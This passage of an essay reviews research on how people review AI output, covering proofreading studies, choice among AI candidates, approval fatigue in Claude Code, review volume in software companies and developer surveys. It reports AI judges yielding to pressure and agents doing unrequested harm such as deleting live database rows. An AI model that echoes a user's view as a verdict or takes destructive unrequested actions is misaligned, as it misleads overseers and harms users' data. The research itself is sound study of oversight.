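People can also find mistakes more easily in text they didn't write. In 1993 the psychologists Meredyth Daneman and Murray Stainton reported experiments in which students spent half an hour writing an essay on student life and later proofread either their own essay or someone else's. Students who proofread after 20 minutes were worse at finding errors in their own essays than in essays they had never seen. Writers know what a sentence is supposed to say, so they may read that instead of the words on the page.

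Later evidence is mixed. A pair of eye-tracking experiments found no such disadvantage at first, and only a weak, statistically non-significant one when people studied their own text until they knew it very well. In *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, 36 people looked for a particular letter in their own essay and in a stranger's, and missed it less often in their own. This suggests that familiarity can help readers as well as mislead them, although spotting a letter requires no judgement about whether the text is right.

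Someone reviewing AI-written code is new to the code but not necessarily to the idea behind it. In the logout example, a diff that lengthens sessions will look right to a developer who asked for longer sessions. A colleague who had seen only the users' complaints might be more likely to ask whether the developer's diagnosis was correct.

### One suggestion or several

In *Better Together?*, Weisz, Muller and colleagues at IBM (2022) tested whether programmers do better with several AI candidates than with one. They asked 32 engineers to translate two pieces of code from Java to Python, with 30 minutes for each. The engineers had help with one of the two from TransCoder, an early AI model for translating code. Half of the engineers received one AI translation and the other half received five. The model was poor by current standards, and even its best translations contained many mistakes.

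The engineers made about half as many errors per line with AI as without it. Having five translations instead of one made no detectable difference to the errors, and both groups got about half of the program's methods (its separate functions) right. But the engineers with five found the task more demanding:

| | One translation | Five translations |
|---|---|---|
| Methods translated correctly | 50% | 52% |
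| Mental demand, out of 20 | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| Frustration, out of 20 | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| Wanted a different number | 3 of 16 wanted more | 9 of 16 wanted fewer |

The quality of the translations mattered more than the number. Engineers who received better translations finished with 0.22 errors per line, compared with 0.40 for those who received worse ones. With groups of only 16, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from receiving five translations, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

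Some engineers started with one translation and turned to the others when they reached a line that looked wrong. Others copied methods from different translations. Combining parts this way could be a good use of several candidates, since the best parts may be spread among them, but some engineers left out code or documentation while copying. Of the 32 engineers, 17 ended up with fewer errors per line than the best translation they had received, but nine ended up with more than the worst. Many never ran their code, though doing so would have revealed many of the errors.

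One engineer who had five AI translations of a Java program reported looking at them much more than at the original code. The original was the only reliable guide to what the program should do, so comparing the translations with one another could not replace checking them against the original. Similarly, a developer who switches between four diffs may stop looking at the request.

In *Choice Over Control*, Dang, Goller and colleagues (2023) found that writers liked having a choice of AI suggestions. They had 129 people recruited online write short texts with help from a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The model offered either one or three suggestions at a time for continuing a sentence. Seventy-five people said they preferred several suggestions, and 23 preferred one. Participants accepted a suggestion 74% of the time when offered three and 55% of the time when offered one.

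One of three suggestions is more likely to fit than a single suggestion, so a higher acceptance rate does not mean that people were less careful. Writers who wanted several suggestions most often said that this gave them a better chance of finding one that suited them. A few who preferred a single suggestion liked not having to decide. Dang and colleagues counted spelling and grammar mistakes and checked that the texts matched their topics, but did not test whether having three suggestions produced better writing.

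The burden of several candidates may come from checking them, which would explain the difference between the two experiments. A writer can read three short phrases in seconds and is the best judge of which one expresses their meaning. An engineer needs much longer to read five translations of about 60 lines each, and can still overlook a mistake.

Dang and colleagues also found that letting writers give the model instructions could partly substitute for offering them several suggestions. In some tasks, writers could tell the model what they wanted, for example "suggest a place". When the model offered only one suggestion at a time, this option raised the acceptance rate from 45% to 65%. A developer who explains the task more clearly may likewise need fewer candidates. However, writing instructions also takes effort, and the writers used them for only about a fifth of their requests.

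Seeing alternatives may also make people more willing to criticise. In 2006 Maryam Tohidi and colleagues asked people to evaluate paper prototypes of a control system for home heating and cooling. People who saw only one design rated it higher and criticised it less than people who saw the same design alongside two others. Politeness towards the designers may partly explain this, and it matters less with an AI system. But a developer who sees only one approach may also have trouble imagining another.

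### Larger sets

*Choice overload* is the idea that too many options make choosing harder. In an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, published in 2000, 30% of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams later bought one, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24. But in 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero. Some had found overload, and others had found that people did better with more options.

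Alexander Chernev and colleagues (2015) looked for the reasons in a second meta-analysis. They found that overload was more likely when the options were complicated, when the decision was difficult, when people were unsure what they wanted, and when they had to make a final choice rather than just browse. A developer who has to merge one of four long diffs before a meeting is therefore more likely to be overloaded than someone browsing four pictures of a bicycle. Most of this research measured whether people chose anything and how satisfied they were, which can be very different from whether they chose well.

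Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, measured how well people chose among AI-generated designs. They asked 156 students, 29 of them drone hobbyists, to pick the best drone for each of three jobs, such as monitoring wildfires. The students chose from two designs for one job, eight for another and 16 for the third. They picked the best design less often from eight or 16 than from two.

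Much of this drop would occur even if people judged every design equally well. Someone who guesses will be right half the time with two designs, but only about 6% of the time with 16. The researchers also counted every design except the best as wrong, so a student who chose a close second out of 16 got no credit. Each number of designs also went with a different job, and some jobs may have been harder than others. Xu and colleagues suggest showing fewer designs at once, but acknowledge that they did not set out to test the number of options.

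A fairer test would give people the same task with two, eight or 16 candidates and measure how much worse their choice was than the best candidate. Showing more candidates could prove useful even if people picked the best one less often, because the best of 16 is usually better than the best of two.

### The pull of the ordinary option

Xu and colleagues designed their experiment to test how a drone's appearance affects people's choices. The students answered each problem under three conditions: seeing only 3D images of the designs, seeing only tables and charts of their performance, and seeing both. They were most accurate with the performance data alone, and adding the images made them less accurate. For the job with two designs, the better drone looked odd. More than 150 students chose it from the data alone, but 55 of them switched to the more conventional drone when they also saw the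 images.

Some of those students may have had good reasons. The researchers had told them to use their engineering knowledge as well as the simulation results, and a simulator can leave out practical problems such as maintenance. Several students said that a lopsided drone would be harder to build or repair, and one doubted that the design with the best figures would work in real life. But if the simulation was accurate, the images led many students to reject the better drone because it looked unusual.

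Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, looked for a similar tendency in choices among posters. Their 50 participants saw sets of eight posters and chose the one they liked most. The researchers had made the posters by hand to control the variation among them, and had placed them on a style scale from very sparse (−3) to very busy (+3). The varied sets covered the whole scale, while the similar sets stayed close to the middle.

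| | Varied sets | Similar sets |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the eight posters | −3, −2, −1, 0, 0, +1, +2, +3 | −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, +1, +1 |
| Posters at the centre | 2 | 4 |
| Posters that the researchers counted as central | 2 | 2 |
| Choices of a central poster | 56% | 34% |

The 22-point difference that Chen and Jiao report does not show how variety affects choice. They conclude that people favour the centre more strongly when a set is more varied, but they say they counted only two of the four central posters in the similar sets. If people chose the other two equally often, the true share of central choices in the similar sets was about 68%, higher than in the varied sets. If the reported 34% did include all four posters, people chose the centre less often than the 50% expected by chance.

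The result for the varied sets is more informative. People chose one of the two central posters 56% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance from a set of eight. They may have been drawn to the middle of the set, or avoided extremes, as people often do when they choose a mid-priced product. But the central posters may also have been the most attractive, since the others ranged from very plain to very crowded. Showing the same poster in the middle of one set and at the edge of another would separate these explanations.

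Choosing a moderate poster is a matter of taste, but in code the unusual candidate may be the only correct one. If three of four attempts at the logout bug lengthen the session and the fourth changes how the server reads its clock, a developer might reject the fourth because it looks out of place. The students' reaction to the odd-looking drone makes this a reasonable concern, though neither experiment involved code. Seeing test results before the diffs might help, since the students chose better when they saw only performance data.

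### When the candidates are nearly the same

Most of these experiments used alternatives that were obviously different, such as Tohidi's prototypes, the drones and the varied posters. Chen and Jiao's similar posters were closer to near-identical candidates, but people chose among them by taste, so there were no shared mistakes to miss.

The five translations in the experiment by Weisz and colleagues are a better match because one model produced all of them from the same Java code. In one set, each translation got 58% of the methods right, which suggests that they may have failed on the same ones. If so, the engineers who received all five had less to gain from the extra four than if the translations had failed on different methods.

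In the better-quality sets, the translation that other engineers received on its own already had the lowest error rate of the five, so choosing a different complete translation could not have helped. In the worse-quality sets, the single translation had the highest error rate. The best of the five had 0.37 errors per line instead of 0.60 for one piece of code, and 0.38 instead of 0.48 for the other. Only eight engineers received five of these worse translations, too few to show whether they took advantage of the better ones.

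People can form a preference even when the options are identical. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position, and they explained their choice by differences that did not exist. A developer who picks the last of four equivalent diffs because its structure seems cleaner may be doing the same. The choice does no harm if the diffs are equivalent, but the developer may mistakenly believe that they have reviewed the code.

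Similarity can also make comparison easier. In 1994 Dedre Gentner and Arthur Markman showed people pairs of words and asked them to list one difference for as many pairs as they could in a limited time. People listed more differences for similar pairs, such as hotel and motel, than for unrelated ones, such as magazine and kitten. Gentner and Markman proposed that people compare two things by matching up their parts, and that a difference stands out when everything around it matches.

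Two near-identical diffs should therefore be quick to compare. If only one checks whether a password is empty, the missing check will be easy to spot side by side, especially with a tool that highlights the differences. The developer may need far less than the ten minutes per extra candidate that the earlier calculation assumed, so even a slightly different second candidate could be worth having.

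The same ease of comparison can draw attention away from a defect that both diffs share, such as a missing password check. Gentner and Markman's volunteers were looking for differences between familiar things, so their experiment cannot show how often programmers would miss such a defect.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Research on *choice blindness* suggests that a developer may be able to explain why one diff is better than another without having compared the two. In an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, people were shown photographs of two faces and chose the more attractive one. The researchers sometimes used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave confident, detailed reasons for preferring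 the face they had rejected.

Wu tested whether the same thing happens with AI-written text. Fifty people recruited online read pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each pair. Four times, Wu then showed each person the response they had just rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They reported 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. Their explanations for the swapped responses were about as long as their other explanations and took about as much time to write.

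In one case, a participant had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The page then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and as the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised it for being specific and accurate. They apparently did not remember their own choice or check the facts in the answer they were defending.

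The 9% figure probably understates how many people noticed something. Nine participants described the swaps afterwards, although they had not objected to any at the time. Some people may have thought they had clicked the wrong button, or that objecting was not worth the trouble. Some of the explanations participants gave for their choices fitted the response they had really chosen, which suggests that they still had some memory of it.

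Many of the original preferences may also have been weak. Participants agreed with earlier reviewers of the same pairs only 56% of the time, when guessing would have produced 50%. A choice between two responses that seem equally good is easier to forget, and mixing them up does less harm. Participants also could not see the two responses side by side after choosing, whereas a developer can usually reopen the rejected diffs. A developer who had spent an hour testing one diff would probably notice if another replaced it.

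The main lesson for reviews of AI output is that a stated reason doesn't show whether the reviewer compared the candidates. A developer who writes "clearer error handling" next to an approved diff may have compared it carefully with the others, or may have found something to praise in whichever diff was on the screen. Asking the developer what the rejected candidates did differently would be a better check.

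Explaining a choice can also strengthen the preference for it. Wu cites experiments in which people who had defended a swapped face preferred that face in later choices, and others in which reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. Requiring developers to justify an approval could therefore make them more attached to a diff they had barely examined.

Having another AI model make the comparison, as some coding tools now do, does not remove the problem. Wu also asked 15 language models to choose between responses and then told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine of the models almost always corrected the false statement, but they could do so by rereading their earlier answer. When Wu had the models give only their choice, without reasons, one model's rate of accepting the false statement rose from 1.5% to 52%.

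The models changed their choices much more often when someone openly disagreed with them. In a separate condition, Wu described each model's choice correctly but pressed it to change, and the typical model did so about 91% of the time. Most of the models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, if a developer tells an AI judge that the second diff looks better and the judge agrees, it may only be repeating the developer's opinion rather than confirming it.

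## Records of how people approve and review AI agents' work

Researchers who plant mistakes in an experiment can count how many of them people miss. But most experiments last an hour or two, and the work seldom matters to the people doing it. Companies that make or use AI agents have logs of real work, which show who approved what and whether anyone commented. These logs cover more people over a longer time, but they seldom show whether people read what they approved or clicked without looking.

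### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Users of Claude Code accept 97% of its approval prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic published these figures to explain the change of default. In *auto mode*, an automated check replaces most approval prompts and blocks actions that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's project.

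Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve commands out of habit. But most of the commands are probably safe and routine, such as running a test, so a user who read every prompt carefully might also approve 97% of them.

The figure for plans shows that users are willing to say no, but not that they check plans well, since they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. They rarely have that reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder. Plans also come less often than approval prompts and are easier to read than commands.

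Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Many of these rules are very broad. For instance, a rule that allows anything written in Python permits almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. These settings should remove many safe commands and some of the least cautious users from the prompts counted. Both effects would raise the rejection rate for the remaining prompts, yet users still reject only 3% of them.

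People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* describes research by Anthropic in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approvals about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which could be a better use of their attention. Or they may have interrupted more because they could no longer reject actions beforehand. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

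Ignoring most prompts can be reasonable. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds, a user would spend about 28 hours reading for each dangerous command caught. That is worthwhile if the command would delete a customer database, but not if it would delete a backed-up folder.

### A trial with one dangerous command

Researchers can test whether people approve dangerous commands as readily as safe ones only if they know which commands are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

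Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Safe requests cannot explain the high approval rate in this trial, so it is much stronger evidence of poor review than the 97% approval rate in ordinary use.

The testers caught very little that the automated check missed. They rejected six of the 116 commands that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring both the testers and auto mode to approve every command would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

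Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. This decline in scrutiny as people answer one prompt after another is called *approval fatigue*, and it resembles the decline over time in laboratory monitoring tasks. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

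Fatigue also cannot explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the command early in a session. Some may already have had a habit of clicking "approve", and others may have read the command without understanding what it would do. The trial does not distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies. Fewer prompts would help people who have stopped reading, but people who do not understand the command need a plainer description of its effects.

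The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files, so they may have checked commands less carefully than people protecting their own work. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The trial could therefore overstate or understate how carefully people normally review commands. Anthropic's article gives no example of the commands, which makes it hard to judge how easily a careful person would have spotted them.

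The 89% for auto mode is hard to judge without the share of safe commands it blocks, because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Anthropic does not report this share for the trial. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one blocked action, so the check lets most work through, but some of those blocks may have been mistakes.

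Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It sells agents that can work for hours on their own, which is hard if they keep stopping to ask permission. It also reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests.

The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions came from people's own projects, so one objection to the trial does not apply to them. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or type of work.

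In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice is consistent with the trial, because reviewing three important actions a day is different from answering a fiftieth routine prompt.

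### Agents' output at Anthropic

Reviewers have more than approval prompts to read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reports how the company's own staff work with agents. It combines usage logs with employment records, calendars, surveys and 17 interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. By August 2026, agents that employees direct in conversation were working six hours for every hour worked by a person. The figure leaves out agents that run entirely on their own. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

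Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write, as Hochstein (2026) explains in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*. They counted the agents' output in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model produces, and assumed that each token is three-quarters of a word and that people read 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours needed to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
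|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

This is about 6.4 million words, which would take 424 hours to read at the assumed speed. A week has only 168 hours, so an engineer could not read all of it. An engineer who read for ten hours a week would cover a little over 2%.

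An agent may write thousands of words while it searches files, tries a fix and abandons it, but a reviewer can usually ignore these and read the final diff. The estimate therefore exaggerates how much a reviewer has to read. It also assumes a speed of 250 words a minute, which suits ordinary prose, but people need longer to check code or a contract.

Employees' attention limits how much the agents do. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that agents spend about 80% of the time in a session waiting for a person. Hochstein notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. A finished diff can wait until after lunch without harm. But if managers treat the waiting as waste, employees can reduce it most quickly by approving more of the agents' work and reading less of it.

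The agents also make it difficult to decide what to read first. One engineer complained that they ask for trivial help as urgently as they would in an emergency. In response, employees write specifications for groups of agents, have one agent review another's output, and build agents that sort the requests from all the others. Wilmers and colleagues call this work of managing agents *meta-work*. Its share of employees' Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22%, and was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) gives the 22% as a share of employees' time, but the share of time may be much higher or lower than the share of sessions.

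Anthropic is an unusual employer because it has early access to its own models and its staff feel pressure to use them for everything. It also benefits if investors and customers believe that agents can do most of a company's work. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing, at a time when the company might soon go public. This commercial interest matters more for the claims about productivity than for the reading estimate, which does little to promote Anthropic's products.

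### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined review at a mid-sized software company during a similar change. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

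| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that another person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5 to 2.1. They cannot be more precise because developers chose when to start using AI, and output later rose even among those who did not use it.

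The number of pull requests at the company roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many without a comment. The share of pull requests with a written comment fell by nearly half, although the total number with one rose by roughly two-thirds. Reviewers were no lazier by this measure, since each gave about as much written feedback as before. That feedback was spread over far more code, as one would expect from attention dilution.

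Meanwhile, the number of pull requests that no other person reviewed grew about ninefold. Some of this growth came from company policy, because towards the end of the period the company began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Developers whose changes took that route had not neglected a required step, and no one claimed that a person had read the changes.

Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share approved without any comment rose from about 56% to 69%. These silent approvals are harder to interpret, because a reviewer may read a good change closely and have nothing to add, or discuss it with its author in person. But reviewers' workload doubled over the same period, so at least some of them were probably reading less.

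Reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI-written code more than other code. He et al. compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company had labelled as AI-written received about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. They were no less likely to have a human reviewer. The decline in review across the company therefore seems to come from the volume of code rather than greater trust in AI. However, the company decided how to apply the label, and AI-written changes may have been harder in ways that size does not measure.

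Careful human reviews did not get faster either. Before the increase in volume, 90% of pull requests with a commented review were finished within about 63 hours. This time peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up mainly by having more changes bypass this queue.

### Why reverts miss many defects

If reviewers were letting more bad code through, developers might have to make more *reverts*, which are changes that undo earlier ones. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and it did not rise among developers after they began to use AI. The Korean summary of Anthropic's staff study similarly reports that developers there deleted or reverted code by agents about as often as code by people.

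This is evidence that review can shrink without immediate disaster. If a large share of the unread changes had broken the product, developers would have had to undo many of them, and they did not. The AI reviewers may have caught faults that people used to catch. Human reviewers may also have found few serious defects even when they had more time, or the agents may have made fewer mistakes than the developers had.

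Reverts record only the defects that somebody noticed, traced to a particular change and fixed by undoing that change. Developers often repair a fault with another change instead, especially if later work depends on the faulty code. They may not notice a security hole until someone exploits it. Code that works but is hard to understand may never be reverted, even though it slows down everyone who edits it afterwards.

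Suppose 40 of every 1,000 changes contain a defect. Within a few weeks, developers notice 20 of the defects, revert five of the changes and fix the other 15. Now suppose lighter review lets 80 defects through, but developers notice only 20 of them in the same period because fewer people have read the code. If they again revert five changes, the revert rate stays at 0.5% even though twice as many defects have reached users.

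Rapid growth also distorts the revert rate, because this month's reverts mostly undo changes from earlier months, when there were fewer changes. The effect was probably small at this company. Its volume grew by roughly 9% a month, so a one-month delay between a change and its revert would make the rate look about a tenth lower than it was.

He and colleagues also checked whether bug fixes followed AI-written changes. In the week or two after such a change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. But bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. The records do not include when each bug first appeared, so developers may have been using AI to clear a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but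 that slower damage remains possible.

Whether the missing reviews matter also depends on what the code does. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) argues that a solo developer whose project has no users can leave most review to tests and AI tools, while a team that handles payments needs someone who knows the system to read the changes. Osmani also warns that some of the most repeated figures on unreviewed code come from companies that sell tools for reviewing or measuring it.

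### Review in open-source projects

Review records in open-source projects are public, so researchers can compare many organisations at once. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 repositories of AI-related code from 224 organisations. The share of pull requests formally reviewed by someone other than the author stayed at about 80% for those with no trace of AI and was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI.

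The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. The share was lowest, under 30%, for contributors the paper calls fleet operators. Reviewers had looked at only about half of these contributors' pull requests in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. Fleet operators may be trusted senior developers whose colleagues had always checked their work less often. Even so, the share fell further as agents came into use.

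*On Autopilot?* (2026) found much less review. Most of the open-source pull requests that people had made with AI were closed without an explicit review. People who had contributed little to a project before got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than even its core members did. One would expect the opposite, because outsiders are less likely to know what a change might break. However, these changes may have been small and easy to judge, and a maintainer can read a change without leaving a formal review.

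The two studies' results differ partly because they cover different projects. The organisations in the first are mostly prominent AI developers, which may require a review before anything is merged. A recorded review in either study shows only that somebody responded.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects that went from human review to review with AI agents. Projects tended to reach a decision sooner when agents took part, especially when agents started the review, but the quality of review did not improve. The agents may not have caused the extra speed, because projects may have used them mainly for simpler changes.

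### Bulk decisions at Cigna

Review times can sometimes show that nobody read the material. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to process claims. The software compared the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and flagged mismatches. A company doctor then signed the denials, often in batches. According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

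At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes each. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors must have relied on the software for most of these decisions.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and does not stop anyone from getting care, because the review takes place after treatment. The software applied fixed rules and was much simpler than an AI agent. If the rules were right, a doctor who read each file might have reached the same decisions. The speed of the approvals shows that the doctors added little, but estimating how many denials were wrong would require properly reviewing a sample of the claims.

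The court dispute is over whether the doctors had to look at each case. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that patients sued in July 2023, alleging that Cigna had rejected hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual examination that California law requires. The judge accepted Cigna's argument that three of the patients could not sue over PxDx denials. In spring 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to continue but dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

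By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers were still questioning its witnesses. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides asked for more time to argue over whether the remaining plaintiffs may represent other patients, with the last filing due in March 2027. The two sides were sharing witnesses with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. The existing schedule set the California trial for November 30, 2027.

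## Surveys and interviews with people who supervise AI agents

Logs seldom show why a developer approved something, so researchers also need to ask developers directly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), asking how they review agents' code, how they respond to permission requests, and how much effort supervision takes.

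The survey received 583 responses, 91 of them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and the rest mainly through LinkedIn and referrals. The researchers discarded almost two-thirds, most of which had taken less than 13 minutes on a questionnaire designed to take at least 20. Five respondents identified themselves as bots or language models, and another pasted in an answer that began "A strong survey response would be". The screening probably also removed some real developers who answer quickly, and people who rush through a questionnaire may rush through approval prompts too. The remaining sample could therefore be more careful than developers in general. It also leaves out people who tried agents and gave up on them.

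### Careful with code, less careful with actions

About half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of those who reviewed code less carefully. This difference could be due to chance. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the answers give little reason to assume that developers who read diffs closely also read approval prompts closely.

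The 61% is less bad than it sounds because it includes developers who were lax about only one of the seven types of action Wu and colleagues asked about. For single types, the share of all respondents who often approved without close review ranged from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for using the internet or outside services. Approving a familiar, harmless request at a glance is reasonable, but it is harder to defend when the request is to read a file of passwords.

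Developers who inspected diffs took more care with four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. But 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey cannot show whether hearing of a problem came before or after the careless approvals, and some developers may have learned about the problems from their own careless approvals.

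For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Among respondents, who could choose more than one answer, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they had stopped caring because the agent kept asking for similar things. Another said they had three hours to deliver some work, so they read none of the code, tested that it ran and shipped it.

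Many people who supervise AI agents deliberately ration their attention. In the survey, 77% said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and some interviewees relax only when a sandbox limits the damage an agent can do. This policy is sensible if supervisors can recognise a risky request at a glance, but the survey did not test whether they can.

### How supervision can be demanding and still save work

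In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents had reduced their workload. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of the developers reported both. They most often gave this rating to reviewing and making sense of code the agent had written (59%), followed by keeping track of changes in different files, sessions or agents (58%) and uncertainty over whether the output was correct and complete (57%). The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed also complained about keeping track.

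The two answers are compatible because one concerns the total amount of work and the other concerns how hard particular parts of it are. Suppose a change takes four hours to write by hand, at an effort of 5 out of 10 per hour, or 20 units in total. With an agent, the developer spends one hour supervising at an effort of 8. That hour is harder than any of the original four, but the change takes 8 units instead of 20. If the developer spends the other three hours supervising three more changes, the four hours take 32 units, so the day is more tiring even though each change takes less effort.

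Agents may also take over the easy parts of a job and leave the difficult ones, as Bainbridge warned in 1983. Among people who find supervision hard, 79% still reported that agents had lightened their workload, compared with 83% of all respondents.

Some of the reported savings may not be real, though. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which experienced developers believed AI had made them faster when they had taken 19% longer. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much time they save.

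Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approve agent-written code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were more likely to agree, which is consistent with attention dilution. The correlation was weak (0.24), and the causation could also run the other way, since a developer who has approved code without understanding it will find the next change harder to follow.

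### What developers hand over and what they keep

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched people supervise agents before asking them about it. Nineteen developers with at least three years' experience each spent about 40 minutes on a task from their own projects, using their usual agents and thinking aloud. They then drew diagrams of how they supervise. Park and colleagues identified seven kinds of work:

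| Stage | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Plan | Sets goals, limits and criteria for success, often with an agent's help |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and changes as it works |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else |
| Review | Checks the finished work by reading diffs, running tests or trying it out |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct |
| Manual fix | Corrects the work by hand |
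| Update assets | Records lessons in files that will guide agents in later tasks |

They started from an older model by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who studied people supervising autopilots and industrial robots. His model had no separate stages for waiting or for reviewing finished work. Parallel load arises while people wait for an agent. One participant used the time to plan another task and start an agent on it, while another sometimes watched YouTube.

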